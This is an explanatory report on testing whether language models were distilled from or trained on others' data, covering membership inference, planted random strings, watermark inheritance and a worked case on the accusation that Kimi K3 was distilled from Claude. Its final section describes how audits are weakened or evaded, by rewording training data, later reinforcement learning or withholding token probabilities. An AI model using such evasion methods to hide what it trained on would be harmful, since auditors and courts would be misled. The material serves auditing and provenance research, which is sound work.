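Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Testers therefore need to compare a high similarity score with the scores of models that had similar data but a different teacher.

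Possible teachers are often related to one another too. Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to three well-known models with undisclosed training data:

- For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin. The dates fit, because R1 came out between the preview version of QwQ and the final one.
- For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview were near the top. R1 also showed a sign that the team associates with o1, a preference for unusual Unicode characters.
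- For GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-ranked candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview.

Taken literally, the last result would mean that OpenAI had distilled its own open model from Chinese competitors. All these models may also have learned something from o1, which ranked low here perhaps because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The team had no suitable earlier checkpoint for GPT-OSS either, and used GPT-2 XL, which is years older. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One team member works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. This is another reason to want an independent replication of the R1 result.

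Similarity also doesn't show which model taught the other. If A and B write alike, A may have taught B, B may have taught A, or both may have learned from C. Release dates can rule out some of these possibilities, but developers can use a model internally long before they release it. If one model writes the answers and another rewrites them before training, there is no single teacher, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would name.

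### A model that gives another model's name

A chatbot can give a competitor's name when asked who it is without having been distilled from that competitor's model, although people often suspect distillation when this happens. A language model has no special access to its own history, so it completes "I am" with a name that its training and the current prompt make likely. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and even a few of them in a public dataset could lead a model trained on it to do the same.

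Suppose 30% of models distilled from a certain teacher sometimes give the teacher's name as their own, and so do 10% of other models. Seeing a model do this would triple the odds that it was distilled from that teacher, but would raise a prior probability of 5% to only about 14%. The 30% and 10% figures are invented, and calculating the real effect requires measuring how often models not distilled from the teacher make the same mistake.

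A correct name is even less informative, because a developer can delete every training answer that contains the word "Claude" with a text search, or teach the model its proper name with a few examples. Removing a preference for certain sentence structures is harder, so attribution methods look for such habits instead. An auditor who still wants to use the name should ask for it in several languages, without a system prompt where possible, and put the same questions to the base model and to comparable models.

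### Whose weights, rather than whose answers

A developer might also have built its model from someone else's weights, which is a separate claim from distillation. A company can fine-tune Llama on answers from GPT, so that the weights come from one model and the style from another. It can also train a model from scratch on a competitor's answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues test for shared weights using the order of the original model's training data. Text from late in training is easier to detect than text from early on, and traces of this order survive later fine-tuning. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows through the new. For a sample of training texts *x*ᵢ, seen at steps *t*ᵢ, they compute the rank correlation

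$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

where π_other is an independent model that corrects for how predictable each text is. If the original developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model can't have learned the order, even if it trained on exactly the same texts. Its expected correlation is zero, so the test has a known false positive rate. None of the innocent explanations for a similar style affects this.

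The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts gives *p* ≈ 0.16, while the same correlation over a million texts gives *p* < 10⁻²⁰. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found that one Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰), although its documentation says it was trained on the version without them.

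The test requires knowing the training order, so usually only the original developer or the user of a fully open model can run it. Token probabilities help, but the team could also estimate them by sampling the next token, even just once at each position. If the auditor can't query the suspect model and has only text it has already written, the simpler version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

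The test has such a clear error rate because the original developer shuffled its data at random before anyone copied the model. A teacher's ordinary answers contain no comparable random choice that an auditor could check for in a student, but the teacher's owner can add one by watermarking the answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that its watermark test detected 96% to 100% of each teacher's students at a 5% significance level.

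## Marks planted in the data before training

An auditor who arrives after training has to estimate how the model would have behaved without the disputed data. Someone who acts before training can avoid this by picking one of several alternatives at random, putting it into the data and keeping a list of the others. A model that never learned from the data can favour the chosen alternative only by chance, and the odds are easy to calculate.

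### One string among many

Suppose the owner of the customer-service dialogues adds a reference number to one of them before sharing the collection, picking the number uniformly at random from *N* candidates. Later, the owner puts each candidate in the same place in the dialogue and ranks the candidates by the suspect model's loss, with the lowest loss at rank 1.

If the developer trained without the dialogue, the draw had no influence on the model, so we can treat the model and its ranking as fixed. Only *r* of the *N* numbers hold ranks 1 to *r*, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of the *N*. Without ties, therefore,

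$$\Pr[\text{rank} \le r \mid H_0] = \frac{r}{N}$$

Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the rest of the training data was. This formula for the false positive rate, unlike their earlier one, averages over the owner's own draw, so nobody has to retrain the model.

With *N* = 1,000, rank 1 gives *p* = 0.001 and rank 10 gives *p* = 0.01. With *N* = 1,000,000, rank 1 gives *p* = 0.000001 and rank 1,000 gives *p* = 0.001. A larger *N* lets a strong trace produce a lower *p*, though it doesn't make the model memorize the number any better. A nine-digit number has a billion alternatives, too many to score, so the owner would rank it against a random sample. With 999 sampled alternatives, the lowest possible *p* is again 0.001.

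The number must not influence other text that the developer might collect. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where people are unlikely to read or quote it. The owner should also deposit the number and the list of alternatives with a third party before release. Otherwise, a judge can't rule out that the owner chose the number after seeing the model's ranking.

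Ranking requires token probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. An owner with only a chat window could instead give the model the text that precedes the nine-digit number and sample 1,000 continuations. These can contain at most 1,000 different numbers in that position, so the chance of an accidental match is at most one in a million. The false positive rate is as clear as it is with ranking, but this test works only if the model has nearly memorised the number.

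A single number in a single dialogue will usually have only a faint effect on the model. The owner can draw a separate number for each dialogue and average the ranks, each divided by *N*. If the model wasn't trained on the dialogues, this average should be about 0.5. If training lowers it to 0.45, *p* is about 0.04 with 100 dialogues and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 1,000. Differences in tidiness between dialogues can't cause a false positive, because each number is ranked only against alternatives in the same dialogue.

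A number planted as a mark in SFT data should be in the support agent's reply, because the loss usually leaves out the customer's question. A number in an RLVR prompt, or in a preference pair that trains only a reward model, would probably leave almost no trace in the released model's probabilities.

### Random strings that are already there

Most data owners have not planted any marks. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that the data already contains, such as file checksums, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to use as the held-out set.

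For each real identifier, the team generated 127 alternatives, ranked it among them using a combination of membership scores, and tested whether the real identifiers' ranks were evenly spread. With 100 identifiers per dataset, all 31 tests on the training data of Pythia and OLMo models gave *p* < 0.01, while the lowest *p*-value in the seven tests on unseen data was 0.066. Seven tests are too few to establish a low false positive rate, so the case for the method depends mainly on the argument that a real identifier's rank would be random if the model hadn't trained on it. That argument fails if the generated strings differ from the real ones in any systematic way, and even incorrect capitalization can cause false positives.

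Those results concern pretraining. In post-training data, such identifiers are most likely to appear in code and software agents' logs, since Rossi and colleagues found many in GitHub and StackExchange text. Ordinary conversations, essays and preference ratings rarely contain them. The customer-service dialogues might contain them if the company's software assigns order numbers at random rather than in sequence.

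The GSM8K mathematics problems had no standard identifiers, so the team varied the numbers in them and recalculated the answers. After fine-tuning a small Pythia model on 100 problems, they got *p* = 0.0000016. But this test is less reliable if the original numbers weren't chosen at random. Someone who writes a problem about selling 48 clips and then half as many may have picked 48 because it halves neatly, and a model could favour such numbers without having seen the problem.

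Natural identifiers can also appear in more than one place. The checksum of a popular file may be on hundreds of web pages, so a low rank for it shows that the model was trained on the checksum from some source, not that the developer used a particular dataset. To test a claim about a private dataset, an auditor should use identifiers that appear nowhere else.

### How a watermark passes from teacher to student

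A company that sells access to a model can mark every answer the model writes. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a watermark ties this choice to a secret key. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens determine a random "green list" of, say, half the vocabulary, and the software raises the probabilities of the green tokens before the draw.

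Suppose the green list after "cold and" includes "grey" but not "overcast". The teacher will then produce "grey" more often in that position. The list changes with the preceding words, so readers see no consistent preference. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of marked text.

A student fine-tuned on these answers learns to give their tokens higher probabilities, including "grey" after "cold and". In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that the student can inherit enough of this pattern for the key's owner to detect it. They call text that leaves such a trace "radioactive", a term from earlier work on images.

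To test a student, the auditor counts the green tokens in its output. If the list covers a share γ of the vocabulary and the student chooses green tokens in a share *g* of *n* scored positions, a conservative *p*-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

as Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) show in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. With γ = 0.5 and *g* = 0.515, 10,000 tokens give *p* ≈ 0.01 and 40,000 give *p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸. The null distribution again comes from a random draw, in this case the draw of the key.

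The test can still give false positives if auditors count the wrong tokens. Auditors often use marked text in their prompts, and a model may copy phrases from it. When Sander and colleagues counted tokens whose preceding words had appeared in the prompt, the test gave an average *p* below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked data. When they excluded those tokens, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

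The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, some of them marked. With access to the model's weights, they detected the marks at *p* < 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the data was marked. With only the model's output text, they needed about 10% marked data and roughly 10,000 queries. If the teacher model's owner had kept the answers it sold to the suspect, 1% was enough even with output text alone.

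The mark transfers best when the green list depends on few preceding tokens, because each context then appears more often in the student's training data. In a smaller text-only test where all the training data was marked, a typical *p*-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the list depended on one preceding token and 0.04 when it depended on four.

### Making the mark easier to detect

Xu and colleagues designed a mark specifically to survive distillation. The teacher's owner doesn't know which model a competitor will train, so it uses a small stand-in, the proxy. Before each draw, the software adds a multiple of the following amount to the teacher's score for token *t*:

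$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t \in G] - L\big)$$

Here *q*ₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, **1**[*t* ∈ *G*] is 1 if the token is on the green list *G* and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with a proxy probability of 0.4 gets +0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only +0.0005. An ordinary green list raises both scores equally, so it also pushes the teacher towards odd words that a student is unlikely to pick up.

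In the hardest setting, the auditor had only text, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The method detected 55 of 100 students without flagging any of 100 clean ones, while an ordinary green list detected 24. (With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.)

The marked teacher solved only 67% of GSM8K problems in this experiment, compared with about 80% when the mark was weaker. Few companies would accept that loss of quality for ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like attempts to copy the model, but then the student's training data may contain too few marked answers for reliable detection.

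Other watermarks avoid most of this drawback by leaving the probabilities unchanged and using the key only to generate the random numbers for sampling from them. *TextSeal* (2026) describes one such method from Meta. Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 70.6% with and without the mark at one setting, and 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it at another. Coding scores were about two points lower with the mark, which *TextSeal* attributes to minor omissions such as a missing import line. In 6,000 comparisons, people saw no difference 79% of the time and otherwise chose marked and unmarked answers about equally often. However, the model's answers vary less when it is given the same prompt repeatedly.

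### Ranking the key

*Watermark Basins*, a paper from October 2026, applies the rank test to watermark keys, using only the suspect's text:

1. Have the teacher answer a set of prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys drawn in the same way.
2. For each key, feed the answers to a small fixed model and compute the gradient, the direction in which training on those answers would push its parameters. Do the same for the suspect's answers to other prompts.
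3. Remove the directions that are common among models known to be clean, since these reflect the task and ordinary language.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients align with the suspect's.

If the real key ranks first, the *p*-value is 0.001. The researchers tested 1,200 student models, built on 24 base models, for each of three versions of the TextSeal watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of students when the watermark used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. Sander and colleagues' token-counting method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

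These rates depend heavily on the training data. With the three-token version and a 1% false positive rate, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's 1,900 training answers were marked, but the detection rate exceeded 90% when three-quarters were marked. Sander and colleagues succeeded with only 5% to 10% marked, but they used a stronger type of watermark, a shorter context and far more data. No single share of marked data therefore guarantees detection.

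The auditor also has to guess what the student learned from the teacher. For 100 students trained on competition-style mathematics, the detection rate at the same settings was 83% on prompts from the same collection, 10% on school mathematics and 1% on general conversation. Detection may also be less likely if the developer trained fewer parameters. The main experiments used large LoRA add-ons (rank 512), and with much smaller ones (rank 16) the detection rate was 16%.

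The guaranteed false positive rate is an average over possible draws of the key, but a company may draw one key and use it against many suspects. The researchers tested each of the 1,000 keys on 129 collections of text from clean models, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of the collections, but one key in ten flagged at least 9.9%, and the worst flagged about a quarter. Some of that spread is chance, since the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated keys could easily flag about 13%. A company should still test its own key on clean models before accusing anyone.

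### After the student's next round of training

*Watermark Basins* found that every student was still detectable at the 5% level after distillation and then reinforcement learning, although the team tested only 10 to 20 students per task. Further supervised fine-tuning made students much harder to detect. The text-only test flagged 21% to 33% of them after fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics, and 3% to 6%, about what chance would produce, after fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning data.

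The mark was still in the weights, and a test with access to them detected 92% to 99% of the students fine-tuned on general reasoning, though it had the advantage of the original distillation data. Sander and colleagues also found that a second round of fine-tuning weakened the mark without removing it. With access to the weights, a typical *p*-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

Text-only tests therefore work best on models that had little SFT after distillation. For a large assistant that went through several rounds of SFT, a negative result is weak evidence that no earlier round included marked answers. Rewriting the answers before training can also hide the mark.

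### Who can use which mark

| Who | What they can do | Access they need to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Plant random numbers, or use natural identifiers if it planted nothing | Token probabilities for supplied text |
| Annotation vendor | Plant different random numbers in each customer's delivery | The same |
| Teacher company | Watermark its model's answers | Text, or preferably weights |
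| Regulator | Keep dated records of others' draws and keys, and run the tests | Whatever access it can require |

Using a different number for each customer would help a vendor find out whose delivery another developer had used. If a regulator held the keys, it could run a test itself, and the teacher company would not have to reveal its key to the accused developer or ask a court to trust the company's own result.

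Some companies have begun to watermark their models' text, though mainly for purposes other than detecting students trained on it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, to comply with EU rules on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice. In *Watermark Basins*, the ranking method detected 78% of 50 students whose teacher used SynthID keyed to the three preceding tokens, at a 0.1% false positive rate. That teacher was a much smaller open model writing mathematical reasoning, so the figure may not apply to Claude. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark because it leaves fewer choices of wording, which suggests that a student trained mainly on Claude's code would be harder to detect.

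According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use its watermark detector, which checks whether Claude processed a given text. Sander and colleagues found this kind of check too weak to detect from a model's output that it was trained on another model's watermarked text. An outside auditor would therefore also need the watermark key, or Anthropic's help in running a distillation test.

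### What a detected mark says about the data

A detected mark is evidence that marked text reached the student, but not that the developer collected it deliberately. The text could have come from a public dataset or from an annotator who used a chatbot. If the mark is a random number that only one vendor's delivery contained, the text could have arrived by fewer routes.

The *p*-value also doesn't measure how much marked data the developer used. When Sander and colleagues trained student models on the same marked answers at two learning rates, one ten times the other, typical *p*-values were about 10⁻³² and 10⁻⁵⁸. Estimating the share of marked data would again require reference models trained on known shares.

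Even an accurate estimate of the share of training data that was marked wouldn't show how much that data improved the model. A student model could have learned most of its mathematics from a small set of marked answers, or little from a large set that repeated what it had already learned. In the *TextSeal* experiments, a student trained on unmarked answers improved from 64.5% to 75.5% on GSM8K, and students trained on marked answers reached 75.2% to 79.9%, so learning the skill did not depend on the mark. To measure what the disputed answers contributed, someone would have to retrain the model without them, which only the developer can do for a closed model.

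## A worked case: the accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot AI had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", The Standard reported. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 the week before. Fable was the most capable Claude model available to the public. Moonshot denies building K3 this way. The public argument has mostly been about who queried Claude and when, although K3's weights are open and anyone with enough hardware can test them.

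### How the dispute developed

Anthropic first accused Moonshot in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot.

In April Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on a huge scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. Asia Times reported that Anthropic had counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, but the letter came before K3 and concerned Alibaba's own campaign.

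After Kratsios's post in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions. He also told Fox Business that "watermarks of our US large language models" were turning up on many Chinese models.

Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of business, denied that the company had built K3 by distilling other models and credited three technical innovations. Another employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days belonged in the Guinness World Records. Other AI experts complained that the officials had given no justification, and argued that distillation isn't theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

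In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a statement of 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval and the lack of evidence. It added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one US company, Thinking Machines Lab, has openly used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its model Inkling. This supports the ministry's complaint about double standards, but it isn't evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

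In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Moonshot and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies also claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and the older Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

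In a newer accusation, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported in late October that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Moonshot model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). These allegations rest largely on anonymous sources, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes, though OpenAI published an account of its defences against distillation in November.

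### What the public evidence supports

Anthropic's evidence comes from its account records. In February, Anthropic traced the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In September, it added that Moonshot had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, while the customers believed Kimi was answering. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted training data from them.

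If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are better evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers than any test of K3 could be. But Anthropic has published counts and conclusions, not the records, and it competes with Moonshot. The link to K3 is also incomplete. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't say which Kimi models were trained on them. Some of the 23 million exchanges may have taken place after K3's release in mid-July.

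The evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable is even weaker. Anthropic says these campaigns targeted its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese company, which gave up and switched to other models. An auditor relying on Anthropic's account alone would conclude that Moonshot had collected answers from Opus, but would have no particular reason to think it had distilled Fable.

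The specific claim about Fable therefore depends on government information that outsiders can't examine. Officials may have sources that Anthropic lacks. They may also be repeating what companies told them, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. If so, the government's accusation and Anthropic's rest partly on the same evidence, and hearing both shouldn't make anyone much more confident than hearing one.

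Very little of the public evidence comes from model outputs. Bessent didn't say which models carried watermarks, how anyone had found them or how often the method gives false positives. If he meant statistical marks tied to a secret key, whoever holds the key could publish a *p*-value, along with proof that Claude's answers already carried the mark when Moonshot collected them. If he meant a familiar writing style or a model that calls itself Claude, that is much weaker evidence than a statistical watermark. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* (2026), but he was giving a general assessment a few days after release, when few people had been able to try the model. In August, Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author of a study of hidden reasoning, told The Stack that his team had seen behaviour consistent with distillation but had "no proof".

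Moonshot's two-week timeline is a good objection to the claim that Fable's answers shaped most of K3's training, if Moonshot couldn't get those answers before July. However, The Standard reported that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so someone must have had access to it before 1 July. A late round of fine-tuning can also be quick, and a few hundred answers from a new teacher can give a model a recognisable style. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The timeline also doesn't rule out that K3 learned from older Claude models.

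### Three claims to test

"K3 was distilled from Claude" could mean any of the following:

1. K3's training data included answers from some Claude model.
2. It included answers from Fable.
3. Claude's answers were decisive, so that K3 would have been much worse without them.

Moonshot's denial is just as ambiguous. Huang's three innovations could account for most of K3's progress even if Claude had written some of its training answers. (Asia Times describes one of them, Moon Clip, both as a way to double training efficiency and as a filter that blocks outside data. Only a filter would bear on the dispute, and Moonshot could then support its denial by showing an auditor what the filter let through.)

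The auditor should also download and test the July weights rather than rely on Moonshot's hosted service. If Moonshot forwards requests to Claude, the service's answers may be Claude's own, and a comparison would find a perfect match whatever K3 had learned. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 27 July as the deadline for releasing the weights.

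With the weights, the auditor can also test the forwarding allegation by sending prompts to the hosted service and computing how probable each reply is under K3's weights. Replies that K3 wrote should be about as probable as samples the auditor draws from the weights at the same settings, whereas Claude's would usually be less probable. Finding no forwarding today wouldn't show that Moonshot never forwarded requests, since it could have stopped.

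### Comparing K3's habits with Claude's

The auditor could begin with SCOUT, the text-only test based on grammatical habits. The candidate pool should include several Opus versions, Fable 5, the GPT and Gemini models available before July, and Kimi K2.5, since K3 may have learned from an older Kimi model. It should also include GPT-6 Astra, which can't have taught K3 because OpenAI released it about seven weeks after K3. If SCOUT picked Astra as the teacher, the auditor would know not to trust the method.

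Claude doesn't show its exact reasoning, so the auditor can compare only final answers. This may greatly weaken the test, as hiding R1's reasoning weakened DistillDetect. The auditor should first train a few open models on Claude's answers, with Anthropic's permission, and check that the test can distinguish them from models trained on other answers.

DistillDetect needs a checkpoint from before the alleged distillation. An older Kimi model would be a poor substitute because it differs from K3 in more than the answers it was trained on, and it may have learned from Claude too. The US advisory dates Moonshot's use of Claude and GPT to mid-2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If Moonshot has a suitable K3 checkpoint, it could share it privately with an independent auditor.

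Even if K3's outputs matched Claude's, there could be other explanations. Moonshot might have used public datasets that contain Claude's answers, or bought conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. K3 could also have picked up Claude's habits from Kimi K2.5's answers. Inkling would be a useful comparison because it learned from K2.5. If it is also unusually close to Claude, the habits may well have passed through K2.5.

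SCOUT is unlikely to settle the claim about Fable. It usually couldn't distinguish R1 from models distilled from R1, and two Claude models may be just as hard to distinguish.

### A better test with Anthropic's records

Anthropic could help an auditor run a much stronger test because it knows which answers it sent to the accounts it attributes to Moonshot. Claude chooses its words partly at random, so each answer is one of many it might have given. This allows the same kind of ranking as with a planted number:

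1. Take a prompt from one of these accounts and the answer that Claude returned.
2. Have the same Claude version write 99 new answers to the same prompt, with the same settings.
3. Compute K3's loss on all 100 answers and record the returned answer's rank, with the lowest loss at rank 1.

If K3 never learned from the returned answers, their average rank should be 50.5. A general resemblance to Claude can't change this, because it affects the returned and new answers alike.

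The test could work even if Moonshot trained on only a small share of the answers. If the trace were as strong as *WildTrace* found after SFT (an AUC of about 0.66), answers used in training would have an average rank of about 35. If Moonshot had used one returned answer in twenty, the average rank of all returned answers would be about 49.7. That gives *p* ≈ 0.003 with 10,000 prompts and *p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 100,000. Using nine new answers per prompt would work nearly as well and cost about a tenth as much.

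These figures are only a guide, since nobody knows how strong the trace would be in a model of K3's size. The new answers must also come from the same model and instructions as the old ones. If Anthropic had changed a hidden instruction in the meantime, K3 might favour the returned answers for that reason alone. The auditor could check for this by repeating the test on answers Anthropic sent to ordinary customers, which should have an average rank of 50.5.

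An independent group should choose the prompts at random and fix the analysis before seeing any of K3's scores. It would have to keep the records strictly confidential, because they contain Moonshot customers' personal and company data. Anthropic would have to show that the accounts belonged to Moonshot, and Moonshot should have a chance to dispute the evidence.

If the records include answers from Fable, the auditor can test those separately from the answers from Opus. A positive result for Fable would be much stronger evidence for Kratsios's claim than a similar writing style. If Anthropic has no record of sending Fable's answers to Moonshot, this test can't address his claim, though Moonshot might still have obtained them through accounts Anthropic hasn't identified.

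### What the results would establish

| Result | Comparison of habits | Ranking of returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | K3 probably learned from text in Claude's style, directly or indirectly | K3 learned from these answers or from copies of them |
| Negative | Another candidate fits better, but Claude may have been an earlier or smaller source | K3 learned little from the exact wording of these answers |
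| Abstention | No candidate is clearly closest, so the claim remains open | The test had too little power to decide |

A positive ranking result would refute a claim that K3 learned nothing from Claude answers. Public datasets or web text would be unlikely to explain the result unless they contained the same answers. The result would not show that those answers were decisive in K3's training.

A negative result would help Moonshot, but the other evidence determines how much. Suppose someone who accepts Anthropic's account puts the probability that K3's data included Claude's answers at 80%. If the test detects such training 60% of the time and has a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers that probability to 63%. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and starts at 20% would end at about 10%.

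A negative result would also be only weak evidence against uses of Claude that don't involve training K3 to imitate its answers. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that such campaigns can also aim to generate training tasks. If Moonshot used Claude in either way, Claude could have helped K3 substantially without supplying any SFT answers.

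K3's performance doesn't settle the third claim. Asia Times cites a comparison in which Fable 5 led in 22 of 35 evaluations, while K3 led in long-horizon coding and terminal use. A student model can surpass its teacher at some tasks through further reinforcement learning, and a developer can come close to a competitor without copying it. Only retraining K3 without Claude's answers would show whether those answers were decisive. Short of that, Moonshot could repeat part of the post-training from an earlier checkpoint while an outsider checks the data.

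The October accusation about K3.1 Pro may be easier to test if Moonshot built that model from K3 and an auditor can get its weights. K3 came out before Astra, so it could serve as the earlier checkpoint that DistillDetect needs, even if K3 had learned from Claude. But if Astra's answers went into K3.1 Pro, they may have hidden some of Claude's influence, so an auditor investigating the July accusation should still use K3.

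## How tests are defeated, and how results are disputed

If an auditor tested Kimi K3 and found no sign that it was trained on Claude's answers, Moonshot might not have used them, or later training might have erased the evidence. Normal training can weaken a test in many ways, and a developer with something to hide can weaken it further. Accusers can also skew a test toward the result they want.

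### What ordinary training does to a test

Repetition makes data easier to detect, so making fewer training passes over the data or removing duplicates weakens a test. Developers do both to save computing time or improve quality, so neither is a sign of concealment.

The effect of later training is harder to predict. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that included half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers from a stronger model. A version of LiRA detected those questions with an average AUC of 0.89, and the plain loss test reached 0.75. After a short run of GRPO on other problems, the AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.61, but the model kept 7.1 of the 8.8 percentage points that the leaked questions had added to its benchmark scores. Four more passes of supervised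 fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement-learning algorithms that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without clipping, GRPO lowered the loss test's AUC by 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipping makes the model gain more confidence on unseen problems than on those it already knows, which closes the gap that the test measures. They computed the scores on the model's own answers, so the result may not apply to an owner who holds the exact training text.

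Watermarks, by contrast, survived reinforcement learning but faded after further fine-tuning. A judge should therefore ask what training followed the disputed data, and whether anyone has tried the test in question after that kind of training.

Fine-tuning on benchmark questions sometimes leaves little to detect, even without later training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, but nearly all the detection methods stayed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind.

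Developers can also limit what the auditor sees. Cai, Shi and colleagues surveyed 11 services in March 2025 for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Four returned no token probabilities, and the others returned them for between one and 20 tokens at each position. Several large providers had restricted their interfaces after researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. That is a legitimate security reason, so withholding probabilities isn't evidence of guilt.

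### Rewriting the training data

A developer could also reword the data before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, ask whether a membership test could still serve as evidence in court. They imagine a dispute between three parties:

- The prosecutor presents a text, queries the model (with token probabilities if available), and claims that the developer trained on the text.
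- The accused is the developer, who may have reworded the text before training.
- The judge can't inspect the training data and has to choose a score above which the text counts as training data.

They argue that a test is reliable enough for this purpose only if rewording that preserves the meaning doesn't change its result. They also point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

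To evaluate existing tests, researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes over documents from five collections, including scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and online discussions. They trained other copies of the model on versions of the documents that language models had rewritten. The milder rewriting method, called SAGE, changed the prose but kept facts, headings and citations. A stricter method also removed document structure, names, numbers and dates. The tests used the original text for every model.

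The table shows results for models trained with LoRA, averaged over the five collections. The best test compares the model's loss with a reference model's loss. Three language models scored usefulness from 0 to 100 by grading answers to questions about the documents.

| Fine-tuning data | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, best test | Texts the best test caught at 1% false positives | Usefulness |
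|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | – | 46.7 |
| Original documents | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17.2% | 49.6 |
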